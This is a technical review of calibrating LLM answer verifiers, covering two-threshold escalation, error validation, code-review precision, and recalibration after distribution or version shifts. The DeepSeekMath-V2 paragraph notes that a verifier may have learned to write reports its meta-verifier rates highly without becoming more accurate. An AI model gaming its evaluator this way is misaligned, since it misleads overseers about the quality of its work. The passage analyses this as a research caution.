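With a single threshold, the system must accept or reject every answer, even those that score close to the threshold. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds instead. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a slower but more reliable checker, such as a person or a program.

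The thresholds move as the system runs. To learn whether its quick decisions are right, the system also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the stronger checker. Suppose the aim is to accept no more than a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers without a strong check. Each time the stronger checker finds a wrong answer with score $w$, the upper threshold $t$ changes to

$$t + \frac{\eta}{q}\left(\mathbf{1}[w>t]-\alpha\right).$$

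The bracket is $1-\alpha$ if the system would have accepted the wrong answer, and $-\alpha$ if not. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the upper threshold rises by 0.95 of a step in the first case and falls by 0.05 in the second, so it settles where about one wrong answer in 20 scores above it. The step size is $\eta$, and $q$ is the chance that the system sent this answer to the stronger checker. Dividing by $q$ means that an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being checked counts ten times. The lower threshold follows a mirror-image rule that uses correct answers to control false rejections, and the upper threshold never drops below it.

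On small sudoku puzzles, where a model fills in one digit at a time, using the stronger verifier on every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method, with both error targets at 1%, solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks. The weaker verifier alone solved 33.6%. The method saved fewer strong checks on the hardest MATH problems, where the weaker verifier's scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when the stronger verifier was always used.

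Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee makes no assumption about the questions, the generator or the cheap verifier, so it survives a change in any of them. But it allows each error rate to exceed its target by

$$\frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}}+\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq},$$

where $N$ is the number of wrong answers so far (or of correct ones, for false rejections), $q$ is now the lowest audit rate, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a 10% audit rate, a step size of 0.05 and $\delta$ at 10%, this margin is about 32 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. A generator that is right 95% of the time takes 20,000 answers to produce the first 1,000 errors. In the experiments the error rates settled close to their 15% targets, so the method seems to work much better than the guarantee requires.

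The guarantee also assumes that the stronger checker is always right. If that checker is another LLM, the method only controls disagreement with it. The error rates are also averages over all answers, so the system could meet its target overall while wrongly rejecting a much larger share of correct answers to hard questions and a smaller share of those to easy ones.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses two thresholds with a fixed calibration set and sends uncertain cases to a second judging method. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. Unlike the method of Kiyani and colleagues, this one doesn't keep adjusting its thresholds during use.

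### Checking the critique before acting on it

Moving the threshold doesn't help when invented objections score as highly as sound ones. A system can instead check each objection before rejecting the answer.

OSVerify does this in two stages. In the first, a model checks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. It lists everything that might be wrong, so many of the proposed errors are minor or don't exist. In the second stage, a validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as nonexistent, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest number of "serious" votes for any single error.

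With gpt-oss-120b in both roles and false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify caught 70% of invalid solutions to the Putnam problems, compared with 38% for whole-solution voting. It caught 85% compared with 69% on another set of competition problems, and 58% compared with 36% on research-level ones. These figures are too optimistic for both methods because the thresholds were picked on the test solutions. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, OSVerify caught 86% of invalid solutions and whole-solution voting caught 41%.

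A plausible reason is that judging one specific claim is easier than searching a long proof for errors. A validator can still make the same mistakes as the model that proposed the error, especially if they are the same model. Training the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors raised the detection rate on the Putnam problems further, to 90%.

In practice, it matters whether an error is serious or minor. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and in each one it found mistakes that human experts confirmed. All the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A system that rejected any paper with a real error would have discarded 11 correct results.

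DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the same idea, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. A second model checks whether the errors in a verifier's report exist and whether they justify its score. Training the verifier with this feedback raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, but did not make its scores for the proofs more accurate. The same meta-verifier supplied the training feedback and rated the reports, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

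Shao and colleagues also used these checks to label new proofs for training. A low score counted only if enough separate reports gave it and most checks of each report confirmed the errors. If no report contained a confirmed error, they labeled the proof correct. They dropped unclear cases or sent them to human experts. A revision system could likewise pass on only the objections that a check confirms. Neither paper measures how many correct answers this would keep from being revised into wrong ones.

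### Fewer comments from a code reviewer

OpenAI chose a lenient setting for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding system. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they put *precision*, the share of comments that are correct, ahead of the share of bugs found, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They judge a possible comment by

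$$P \times S - V - (1-P) \times A,$$

where $P$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $A$ is the harm from a false alarm. A comment is therefore worth making when $P$ exceeds $(V+A)/(S+A)$. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would cost an hour, the reviewer should speak up when it is at least 21% sure. For a slip that would cost only 10 minutes, it should be 75% sure.

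Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. On code written entirely by Codex, the reviewer commented on 36% of proposed changes, and 46% of those comments led to an edit. These figures measure precision only roughly, since a developer can follow a bad comment or ignore a good one. They also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

A developer who reads the comment can dismiss a false alarm, which limits the damage. If an agent applied every comment automatically, a false alarm could break working code, so $A$ would have to be higher.

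Trębacz and colleagues use different settings for verifiers that train the code-writing model. During training, a verifier can raise more false alarms to catch more mistakes, and it can see extra information about the task. A threshold set for training is therefore likely to be too strict for a product.

### When to set the threshold again

A threshold set on one generator's answers may not work for another's. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a filter that removes doubtful claims from answers. When they set its threshold on claims by GPT-4 and used it on answers from a small open model, the share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), however, a guarantee of agreement with human judgements held for answers from models that were absent from the calibration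 data, perhaps because that data covered a range of models. Even if the false rejection rate carries over, the repair and damage rates need measuring again, because the new generator will respond to critiques in its own way.

A threshold set on one mix of tasks may fail on another. Balaji set thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded its cap in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. This is expected because the share of accepted answers that are correct depends directly on accuracy before verification. The false rejection rate doesn't depend directly on that accuracy, but a cap on it can still fail on harder questions, because verifiers reject a larger share of the correct answers to them.

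The difference in accuracy between two tasks does not reliably predict whether a calibration from one will work on the other. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 1,176 transfers between tasks with 13 LLM judges. The correlation between the accuracy gap and how badly the calibration failed was only 0.25, and 0.09 with a second generator.

A threshold set on ordinary answers may fail if the system starts generating many candidates and keeping the best-scoring one. When Balaji picked the best-scoring of 32 candidates, the error rate among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the cap in three of the four cases where the method produced enough thresholds to tell.

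**A new verifier or prompt.** In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the selected top 30% changed. It still wrote a different, specific assessment of each proposal, so someone reading a few reviews would probably not have noticed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of the new version's scores but had no effect on the old version's.

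Zhang and Yang suggest auditing about 200 calls before switching to a new verifier. They advise against using the new verifier if its scores bunch together, and recommend rescoring all the answers if it ranks them in a different order. If the scores have only shifted up or down, a new threshold is enough.

Some changes happen without notice, such as users starting to ask harder questions. A regular random audit can detect them, though a small audit will often miss them. Suppose the false rejection rate was 5% at calibration, and each month someone checks the verifier's verdicts on 100 answers known to be correct and raises an alarm if it rejected ten or more. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be an alarm in about 3% of months by chance, but if it had doubled to 10%, there would be an alarm in only about 55% of months.
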